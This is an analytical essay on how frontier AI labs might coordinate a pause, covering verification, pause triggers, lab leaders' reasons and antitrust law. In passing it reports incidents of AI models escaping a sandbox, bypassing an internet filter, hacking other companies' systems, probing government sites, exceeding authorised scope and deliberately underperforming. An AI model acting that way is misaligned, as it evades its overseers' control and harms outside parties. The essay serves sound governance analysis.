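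The second option lets some research continue. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. A lab with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for making its models more capable. The group assumes that discoveries from the safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5,000 chips. The group would start with a safety share of 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold pre-approved material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors to allow further redactions. Auditors would also test internal models and watch for any that deliberately underperformed.

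As an alternative to these shares, companies could agree to use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. The legal wait Amodei proposes is two to three months. Auditors would have to look at what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The rule would slow companies most if AI were speeding up its own development, so people who doubt that this will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

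The last option is a cap on risk. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. The group's example is a limit of about 1% per company per month. Three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. The group calls this enormously high, but its example puts the chance at 75% if the companies race. The group considers a well-run risk cap the best of the four options, because companies could go faster whenever they showed it was safe. The cap also depends on judgement more than the other options do. Companies would lobby the assessors, and METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates for the government to average.

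In a footnote, the group suggests that companies could agree on a risk level voluntarily and lower it together in stages. It calls this very fragile, since any frontier company could leave and start the race again.

### What Altman told OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's leaders have considered more drastic options. In September, Altman told employees that the company might slow down together with several other labs, but that some of them might refuse, as Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. In mid-October, he described three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information first reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and the details below come from other outlets' accounts of the story.

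Altman favoured an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. OpenAI had proposed such a body in 2023, one that could inspect AI systems, demand audits and track compute and energy use. His "Demis plan", named after Hassabis, would merge the leading labs or put them under one organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to cut its rivals off from computing power. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

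Only the agency would have to verify what rival labs were doing, because the other two proposals leave no independent rivals. Altman said OpenAI would choose which path to support within a year. Inc. Russia reports that he also complained that there were few proposals for a speed limit on AI and almost no workable ones, and said OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground.

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to decide when AI becomes too powerful to develop or release safely. A post by The Information, quoted in Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development*, said staff called this work "pacing 2.0" and that it would set limits on systems that can continuously improve themselves. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find pacing difficult even before it tried to get every frontier developer to agree.

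A common limit is hard to define partly because of the weaknesses of perplexity described earlier. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) also identifies these weaknesses as an obstacle to basing a rule on perplexity. OpenAI's broader idea of limiting AI relative to human intelligence would also require measuring human intelligence, which is itself a problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI hasn't said how anyone would enforce such limits or what governments would do.

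### A suspected breach, day by day

Suppose five labs adopt the auditor-run version of coordinated pausing. A model fails a test, and all five must stop training large models, except for safety research. Six weeks later, an engineer leaves lab A for lab B and tells the auditor that lab A has been training a large model since the pause began.

The auditor orders lab A to preserve its records that day. By day 5, evaluators inside lab A find the job in the logs, where it is labelled as safety research. By day 12, they have re-run samples of it and confirmed that the logs are genuine. Lab A has until day 16 to explain itself, and on day 30 a panel that the labs chose in advance rules on the case. These deadlines are invented and fairly optimistic. The ruling would come about 2.4 months after the training began, just within the 2.6 months that the less patient labs in the repeated game could tolerate.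 The ruling would come too late if the secret model gave lab A a lasting lead.

During the inquiry, lab B has to decide whether to wait or openly go back to racing. If lab A is cheating, lab B loses 4 by waiting a month, because it gets 2 instead of 6. If lab A is honest and lab B openly goes back to racing, the agreement ends and lab B loses 4 a month from then on, which is worth 20 today with δ at 0.8. Assuming the panel finds the truth, lab B should wait unless it is more than 83% sure that lab A is cheating, or more than 95% sure with δ at 0.95. One former employee's account would rarely justify that much confidence.

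Lab B would lose less by waiting if lab A had to suspend the disputed job as soon as the evaluators found it. Lab B could also prepare data and staff for a training run without starting it, so that it could respond quickly to a bad ruling.

### When the labs agree on the facts

Suppose the evaluators find that lab A trained a model to catch other models misbehaving, and that this model also writes better code than the lab's other models. Lab A calls the work safety research, which the agreement allows, but lab B calls it a breach. More inspections won't settle the dispute, because both labs agree on what happened.

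A similar dispute followed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. Some safety advocates said METR's result alarmed them so much that they felt physically ill. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were more sceptical. Their objections were that the redacted report lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to explain its progress. If an agreement had used Anthropic's phrase as its trigger, the labs would have had to settle what "dramatically" and "attributable" meant while deciding whether to stop work.

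If labs had one such dispute a year and treated it as a breach, they would face a false alarm in about 8% of months. In the earlier calculation for cartels and labs, false alarms at that rate meant honest labs spent between 17% and 38% of their time racing. Better monitoring wouldn't prevent these false alarms, because they would come from the wording of the agreement.

A trigger can be unclear even when it includes precise numbers. Anthropic's draft bill would let the US Commerce Department halt training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, 龙 reports. Officials would still have to predict what the model could do. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban what Casar calls AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and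 Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Companies and officials could also disagree about whether a model fits that description, even after seeing the same test results.

The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty deciding when to start. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company faces that choice, so nobody can observe which option companies would pick. The group worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this point, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

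Rules based on dates or shares of compute are much easier to apply, but they sometimes restrict the wrong things. The group calculates that most of the delay from fixed compute shares would come while models are still relatively weak, whereas it would prefer to slow down later. Labs may still be better off with a crude rule that they all interpret the same way.

### What ends a pause

Anthropic has said that a credible pause needs rules for "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", as Felstead quotes it. The rule for lifting a pause can cause as much trouble as the trigger. OpenAI wants developers to pass the first capability threshold only when they can monitor their models well enough, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Until the labs agree on what counts as well enough, a lab eager to resume could claim to have met the condition while a more cautious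 lab disputes that anyone has.

A fixed end date avoids this argument but may arrive before anyone has solved the problem. Amodei's proposed wait before using new models in AI research combines the two approaches. It would end after 60 to 90 days unless a qualified agency extended it. A private agreement could give its auditor the same power, with a limit on the number of extensions. The labs would agree on that limit more easily before they knew whose model had failed.

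## The reasons lab leaders give for not pausing

The designs in the previous section are useful only if the labs want a deal. Lab leaders have often explained why they haven't paused, and their reasons give some idea of whether better inspections would change their minds.

Some of these reasons are objections to pausing alone, and others are objections to pausing at all. A lab that fears falling behind would not have that fear if every lab paused. A leader who thinks AI will soon cure diseases has more reason to object to a pause by every lab, because the others could still find the cures if only one lab stopped.

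| Reason | Who gave it | Against pausing alone? | Against pausing together? | Would verification remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would overtake | Anthropic in June, Altman in October | Yes | No | Yes, if all the close rivals join |
| China would overtake | Amodei in September and November, Zuckerberg in August | Yes | Only if China stays out | Only if China joins |
| Nobody can check compliance | Amodei in January, Anthropic in June | No | Yes | Yes |
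| The law may forbid it | Amodei in September | No | Yes | No |
| The time would not be useful | Amodei in September, about 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The benefits are too great | Amodei in November | Weakly | Yes | No |
| No general pause is needed | Zuckerberg in September | Yes | Yes | No |

All the dates are in 2026. Amodei appears in most of the rows, partly because he has written the most on the subject.

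### Anthropic's changing conditions

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing stronger models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, without waiting for other labs to do the same. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have to stop under this rule.

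In June, Anthropic offered to pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" verifiably stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). The company wouldn't go first. In passages Felstead quotes, it argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

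This is mainly an argument against pausing alone, but not everyone believed Anthropic's offer to pause together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the offer was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic had given few specifics beyond citing the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model.

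By September Amodei was arguing that the labs had to slow down. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because nobody could say what the labs would have done with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

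Even then, he committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, letting in evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. The criticism was fair in September but became less so in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks without asking its rivals to do the same.

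Amodei still rejected a full pause in the essay that announced the delay. He gave three reasons: the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states might develop it first, and his belief that it is possible to build AI safely. A verified agreement that included China would address only the second, so by his own reasoning even perfect inspections might not make him want a full pause.

This is hard to reconcile with the June statement, though not impossible. Anthropic had talked about a temporary pause, and a few months' delay would postpone much smaller benefits than an indefinite halt would lose. Amodei may also have been thinking of a pause by the United States alone. thezvi reads the remark about authoritarian states that way, and wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause by all the relevant parties. If he would, verification is a large part of the obstacle.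 If he wouldn't, verification matters much less for a halt, though it could still matter for the slower pace he does want.

Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He didn't make this depend on what rivals did, so it goes further than the June pledge in that respect. But Anthropic itself would decide whether AI could be built safely, and thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would recognise the danger in time.

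### Altman on slowing down without stopping

OpenAI called for cooperation before the incidents of 2026. In November 2025 it wrote that frontier labs should agree on safety principles and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025). In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Neither statement commits OpenAI to stopping at a particular point.

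Altman went further on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that he distinguished slowing from stopping, saying that progress should be slower than it could be but would still be fast. He said that competition between American companies was no excuse for recklessness, and that labs could start earning each other's trust without waiting for an antitrust waiver. He wanted government help mainly with international coordination. He conceded that the industry's older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models, whereas much of the danger now arises during training. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

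A month later Altman reportedly said that OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that OpenAI would slow down enough to avoid recklessness but no further. They also leave him a lot of discretion, since OpenAI decides what counts as reckless.

Altman and Brockman wrote in their 30 November essay that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

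Their complaint that OpenAI can't tell whether rivals keep comparable standards is close to the distrust argument. But their proposal names no verifier and no penalty for a breach, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, but a company held back mainly by its inability to check on rivals would have good reason to work out those details early. Amodei instead proposed legislation, which he considers the only way to get every company to comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

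Hassabis and Musk have given fewer reasons. Asked at Davos in January, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, which leaves open what Google DeepMind would do alone. Musk signed the 2023 request for a six-month pause and founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, the same year.

### Zuckerberg's case against a pact

Mark Zuckerberg is the only one of the five who has openly rejected coordination. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he told NBC News, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He said that each lab should take the time it needs when it finds a problem, and that there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

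Zuckerberg argued that a lab that neglects alignment will lose business, because people won't hand their messages and money to an agent that ignores their instructions. He added that a company whose model causes harm also faces "significant liability". As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. "[W]e didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he wrote in a post quoted by ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). If he is right, labs don't need to trust each other, because each already has enough reason to be careful.

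He also thinks a coordinated slowdown could be dangerous in itself. In his August essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the most dangerous outcome is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. An agreement that limited releases could lead to that outcome, since the labs would go on building models that nobody outside could use or test.

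Another reason is that a delay could help rivals catch up. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy most innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could cede the country's lead. He would rather give the government early versions of a model during training, so that officials could fix weaknesses in important systems before the public gets the model. This might deal with some threats without delaying the model's release.

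He opposes making one lab's pace depend on an agreement with the others, but he accepts some other kinds of restraint. He agrees that American labs might sometimes have enough of a lead to take more time, and Meta is giving its independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releases. In September he also backed independent evaluators and said Meta had committed most of its compute to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

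The incentives he describes are real but much weaker for a catastrophe than for a faulty product. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability would make them take account of about 2% of the harm. Customers can't do much either, because they don't see the models a lab uses only for its own research.

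A second difficulty for Zuckerberg's position is that competition gives each lab an incentive to do what he wants labs to avoid. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote a substantial amount of compute to this "will inherently fall behind". His solution is to build so much computing capacity that labs can stay competitive in self-improvement while using most of their chips for people's own goals, and to have several labs reach that point at about the same time. He says labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour. They would then need to coordinate quickly, which would be easier if they had already agreed how to do it.

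The technology newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg has turned safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. His essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). The hack is evidence that the existing incentives hadn't kept Meta's own models under control, though it doesn't refute the argument about concentrated power.

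### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most important work while its rivals carried on, which the distrust argument seems to rule out. The decision, which Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, came after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. Axios put the main pause at two weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

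A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the flagship model it had begun rolling out earlier that month.

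| Date | What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| By 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved |

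OpenAI has acknowledged a competitive setback. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI put 25% of its production engineering projects on hold while it rushed to improve security after the Hugging Face incident. That percentage doesn't measure how much ground OpenAI lost, but its competitor Anthropic didn't wait and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

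These pauses disprove the strongest version of the distrust argument, that no lab will stop without proof that its rivals have stopped. They are still consistent with a weaker version, that a lab will stop alone only for as long as stopping is in its own interest. OpenAI had self-interested reasons to pause, because its agents had broken into other companies' systems, another such attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and a model that exceeds its authority is hard to sell to a business.

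Self-interest alone could lead a lab to pause for a while, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab loses 2 units of progress for each week it pauses, while the reduced risk of disaster is worth 5 units to it in the first week, 3 in the second, then 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The lab would pause alone for two weeks, because in the third it would lose more than it gained. Now suppose the reduced risk is worth as much to each of the other four labs. The third week is then worth 7.5 to the five labs together, and the fifth is worth 2.5, still more than the 2 lost. The best length for the group is five weeks. The labs would need an agreement, and some way to check it, only for the three weeks that no lab would choose by itself.

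OpenAI's two weeks in August fit this picture well, but the open-ended pause in September fits less well. A better test would be a lab that held back a model for many months while its rivals were catching up, even though it considered the model safe enough to sell. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public between February and June is perhaps the nearest case. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If he is right, that was a substantial sacrifice. But Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, the position in which its February policy still allowed for a pause, and it limited the model's release without necessarily stopping development.

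Anthropic's six-week delay seems to have been easier to afford. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

### What a conditional pledge is worth

A lab that promises to stop if everyone else stops gives up almost nothing if they never do. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. If seven developers, five American and two Chinese, all had to join, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only 21% of the time. If a pause would cost a lab $10 billion, the pledge's expected cost would be $2.1 billion, and far less if the lab knew that one rival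 would refuse.

By late September, the condition seemed unlikely to be met. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Zuckerberg had rejected coordination and that Trump had refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A lab leader could therefore endorse pacing in public with little risk of having to slow down much. Alberto notes that readings of Amodei's essay ranged from marketing before the share sale to a sincere proposal that didn't go nearly far enough.

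This doesn't show that the pledges are insincere. A leader who wanted to pause but feared cheating by rivals would make the same promise as an insincere leader, so the promise should change a rival's mind only slightly. Suppose OpenAI initially sees a 50% chance that Anthropic would keep to a joint pause. If a sincere company would make the pledge 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, OpenAI should raise its estimate to 60% after hearing it. That is still too low, because in the assurance game described earlier OpenAI needed to be more than two-thirds sure before restraint became worthwhile.

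Actions that an insincere company would rather avoid are better evidence of sincerity. If sincere companies would let in outside evaluators 60% of the time and insincere ones only 20%, the same starting estimate would rise to 75%, enough for restraint. Anthropic's agreement with METR is one such action, although it would be stronger evidence if evaluators could see the information most relevant to a limit on development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standards to work better once embedded evaluators are in place.

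A lab that would gladly pause if it could check on its rivals should be willing to pay a good deal for the means to do so. Yet verification research is still a tiny field, although its prototypes would be cheap for companies of this size. The labs may think that governments should pay for the research, or doubt that the technology will be ready in time. Either would be a reason to spend less, but their spending is still surprisingly low for companies that describe the lack of verification as a main reason not to pause.

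## What would change if the antitrust risk were removed

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani reported. As worded, the waiver would let rival labs discuss a pause but not agree to one. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

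### What legal protection could cover

Only Congress can create a new exemption. Federal agencies can announce how they read the law and whom they plan to prosecute. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive, but it binds only the agencies, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes two existing laws that Congress could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of a joint research project before condemning it, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a narrower activity but gives it more protection, declaring that exchanging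 information about cyber threats doesn't violate antitrust law.

| Form of protection | Who grants it | What labs that agreed to pause would still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, or a letter approving one plan | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Suits by customers and states, or a change of mind at the agency |
| A wider joint-research law | Congress | Suits for actual damages, if a court finds more harm than benefit |
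| A full exemption | Congress | No antitrust suit over anything the exemption covers |
| A law that requires the pause | Congress | Very little, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

### An agreement under a full exemption

If Congress passed a full antitrust exemption for any agreement among the five American labs to limit or delay their work for safety reasons, the labs could talk and sign terms with almost no legal risk in the United States. They could also use some penalties that are legally risky now. But exchanging convincing evidence and discovering breaches would still be nearly as hard.

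OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). An antitrust exemption would let labs discuss more. They can already warn each other about a vulnerability at little legal risk, but Mondaq considers discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation riskier. With an exemption, the people who plan training runs could compare their schedules openly.

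An antitrust exemption would most affect the terms of an agreement. The labs could write a contract with a cap, a start date and a penalty, which few lawyers would let them sign today. They would still have to agree on what the cap measured and what counted as safety research. An American exemption also wouldn't bind the European Commission, which enforces its own rules against cartels.

Only some evidence would become easier to share. Chip inventories, suppliers' bills and evaluators' yes-or-no reports could reach an intermediary within weeks. Anthropic would also be free to show OpenAI its training code, but it would still have commercial reasons to refuse. An exemption would not produce equipment that can show what an entire frontier data centre has computed, and nobody has yet demonstrated such equipment.

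An exemption would barely improve the labs' chances of finding a breach. Evaluators inside one lab could report to the others without worrying that their reports would prove an illegal agreement. But whether they noticed a secret training run would still depend on their access, their skill, and whether someone told them about it.

Antitrust law never stops a lab from responding to a breach by going back to racing, which is the harshest penalty in the repeated game. Labs do need legal cover for milder penalties, such as reducing a cheat's compute allowance or jointly refusing to rent it chips. An exemption would help by providing that cover, since the evidence from cartels suggested that mild penalties keep agreements alive longer. It wouldn't take away a lead that the cheat had already gained, or give the labs power over a developer that had never signed. It also wouldn't guarantee that courts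 would enforce the contract, so Congress might have to say that they should.

### Why a believable pause is also easier to prosecute

To win a case under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement. Felstead therefore sees little legal risk in a purely voluntary pause, where each lab decides for itself, but he also thinks such a pause would achieve little.

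Each feature that makes a pause more believable also gives an antitrust plaintiff more evidence, so a lab's lawyers would prefer the version of the pause that its rivals would trust least. A duty to notify produces dated messages between competitors about products they are holding back. Verification produces records comparing every lab with a common limit. A penalty shows that the promise was binding.

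The auditor-run scheme reduces this conflict without removing it. Felstead considers the scheme's separate contracts easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, and a court might look at that effect and ignore how the contracts were arranged.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead notes that the charter doesn't define such a project or say how anyone would measure "close". Without those details, rivals couldn't say with confidence whether OpenAI was keeping the promise. But Felstead thinks that if OpenAI worked them out with a competitor, the clause could become an illegal agreement.

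The earlier assurance game can show how the two obstacles combine. Restraint was worth 10 to a lab if its rival did the same and 2 if the rival raced. Racing was worth 8 and 6 in the same two cases. Suppose joining an agreement also exposes a lab to lawsuits with an expected cost of 1 a month, which it avoids by staying out and racing, and good inspections would raise its confidence in its rival from 60% to 75%.

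| | Legal risk remains | Congress grants an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections (60% confidence) | Restraint 5.8, racing 7.2 | Restraint 6.8, racing 7.2 |
| Good inspections (75% confidence) | Restraint 7.0, racing 7.5 | Restraint 8.0, racing 7.5 |

The lab shows restraint only when it has both the exemption and the inspections. If Congress granted the exemption first, the lab would keep racing, and an observer might wrongly conclude that antitrust law had never mattered. An observer who saw good inspections fail to produce an agreement without the exemption could make the same mistake about verification. So the exemption may be necessary for a verified pause but not sufficient.

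Some measures would help with both obstacles. An intermediary that passed on only yes-or-no answers would protect the labs' secrets and keep competitors from learning each other's plans, one of antitrust enforcers' concerns. Felstead suggests that Congress could permit output restrictions linked to specific safety triggers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. An official reviewing such a pause could demand evidence that the labs were complying.

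A law that required a pause would go furthest, since it would end the conspiracy problem and could compel labs to admit inspectors. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### The argument over the waiver

Altman replied to Amodei on 14 September that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin giving people confidence. A lab can let in evaluators or test its models more carefully without a waiver, but may still need one before it promises rivals that it will slow down, so Altman's reply contradicts Amodei less than it seems to.

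Current and former antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic to the request. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies might be building a barrier against smaller ones. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws covered AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought current law left enough room for safety work and said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

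Ferguson doesn't oppose guidance in principle. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but Felstead notes that Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new ones. A lab might still hesitate to ask the FTC for an opinion, because the agency is also investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

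The officials' reassurances and Felstead's warning mostly concern different conduct. Woodward referred to a 2014 policy statement on sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq considers that statement a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports, but it doesn't necessarily settle whether labs may agree on the pace of development. Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*), but his firm is less confident about agreements to slow development.

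The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), put the harder question to a group of antitrust experts, asking how the law should treat competing firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published seven answers without names:

- Two rejected an exemption and didn't ask for guidance. One of them wanted regulation in advance, because the major developers had already proved that they lacked the right incentives, and the other suggested a standard-setting organisation.
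- Three rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted prompt replies to companies that asked the agencies about a particular plan, while warning that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.
- One preferred guidance because Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete. This expert also objected to letting agencies trade harm to competition against safety, which the Supreme Court may have ruled out in the 1978 engineers' case.
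- One would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without them.

These answers weaken the case for going to Congress. But they don't fully address Felstead's point, because the guidance most of the experts favoured can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing over a pause.

Hanley and Rao (2026) make the sharpest criticism in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, where they call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But their Washington Monthly article also sets out how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

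A company could use a request for an antitrust waiver as cover for ordinary collusion, or as an excuse to do nothing while it waits. That excuse would be weaker for talks, which OpenAI held without a waiver, than for a binding slowdown, where the legal danger is real. Four of the companies were in court within a week of Amodei's essay.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The four subscribers who sued on 18 September want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

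Stan reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei's essay was the proposal, his rivals' approving posts were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about working together was the confirmation.

The plaintiffs also say that Amodei's waiver request shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption shows intent. They argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The engineers lost their 1978 case for much the same reason. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

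A weakness in the case is that the executives endorsed a general direction but no specific terms. None of them promised to delay a model by a certain date, and Musk's entire comment was "Dario is right".

The court has so far dealt with a procedural dispute. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 27 October 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this. The judge then refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). On 19 November, Legal 500 said the court had not yet answered the main question, whether labs may lawfully agree to slow down.

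The outcome of the case could affect even designs that seem to need no waiver, such as small reciprocal steps. If the court accepted that public posts can amount to an offer and an acceptance, announcing such a step would become risky too. If the companies won because they had agreed on nothing definite, labs could speak more freely in public but would learn very little about whether a binding, verified pause is legal.

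The suit also gives labs a reason not to request a waiver. The plaintiffs quoted a company's request, which had not been granted, as evidence against that company.

### What each explanation predicts

Antitrust law, the difficulty of verifying compliance, and unwillingness to slow down can each explain why the labs have signed no binding agreement to do so. Each explanation would lead us to expect different behavior from the labs in other areas.

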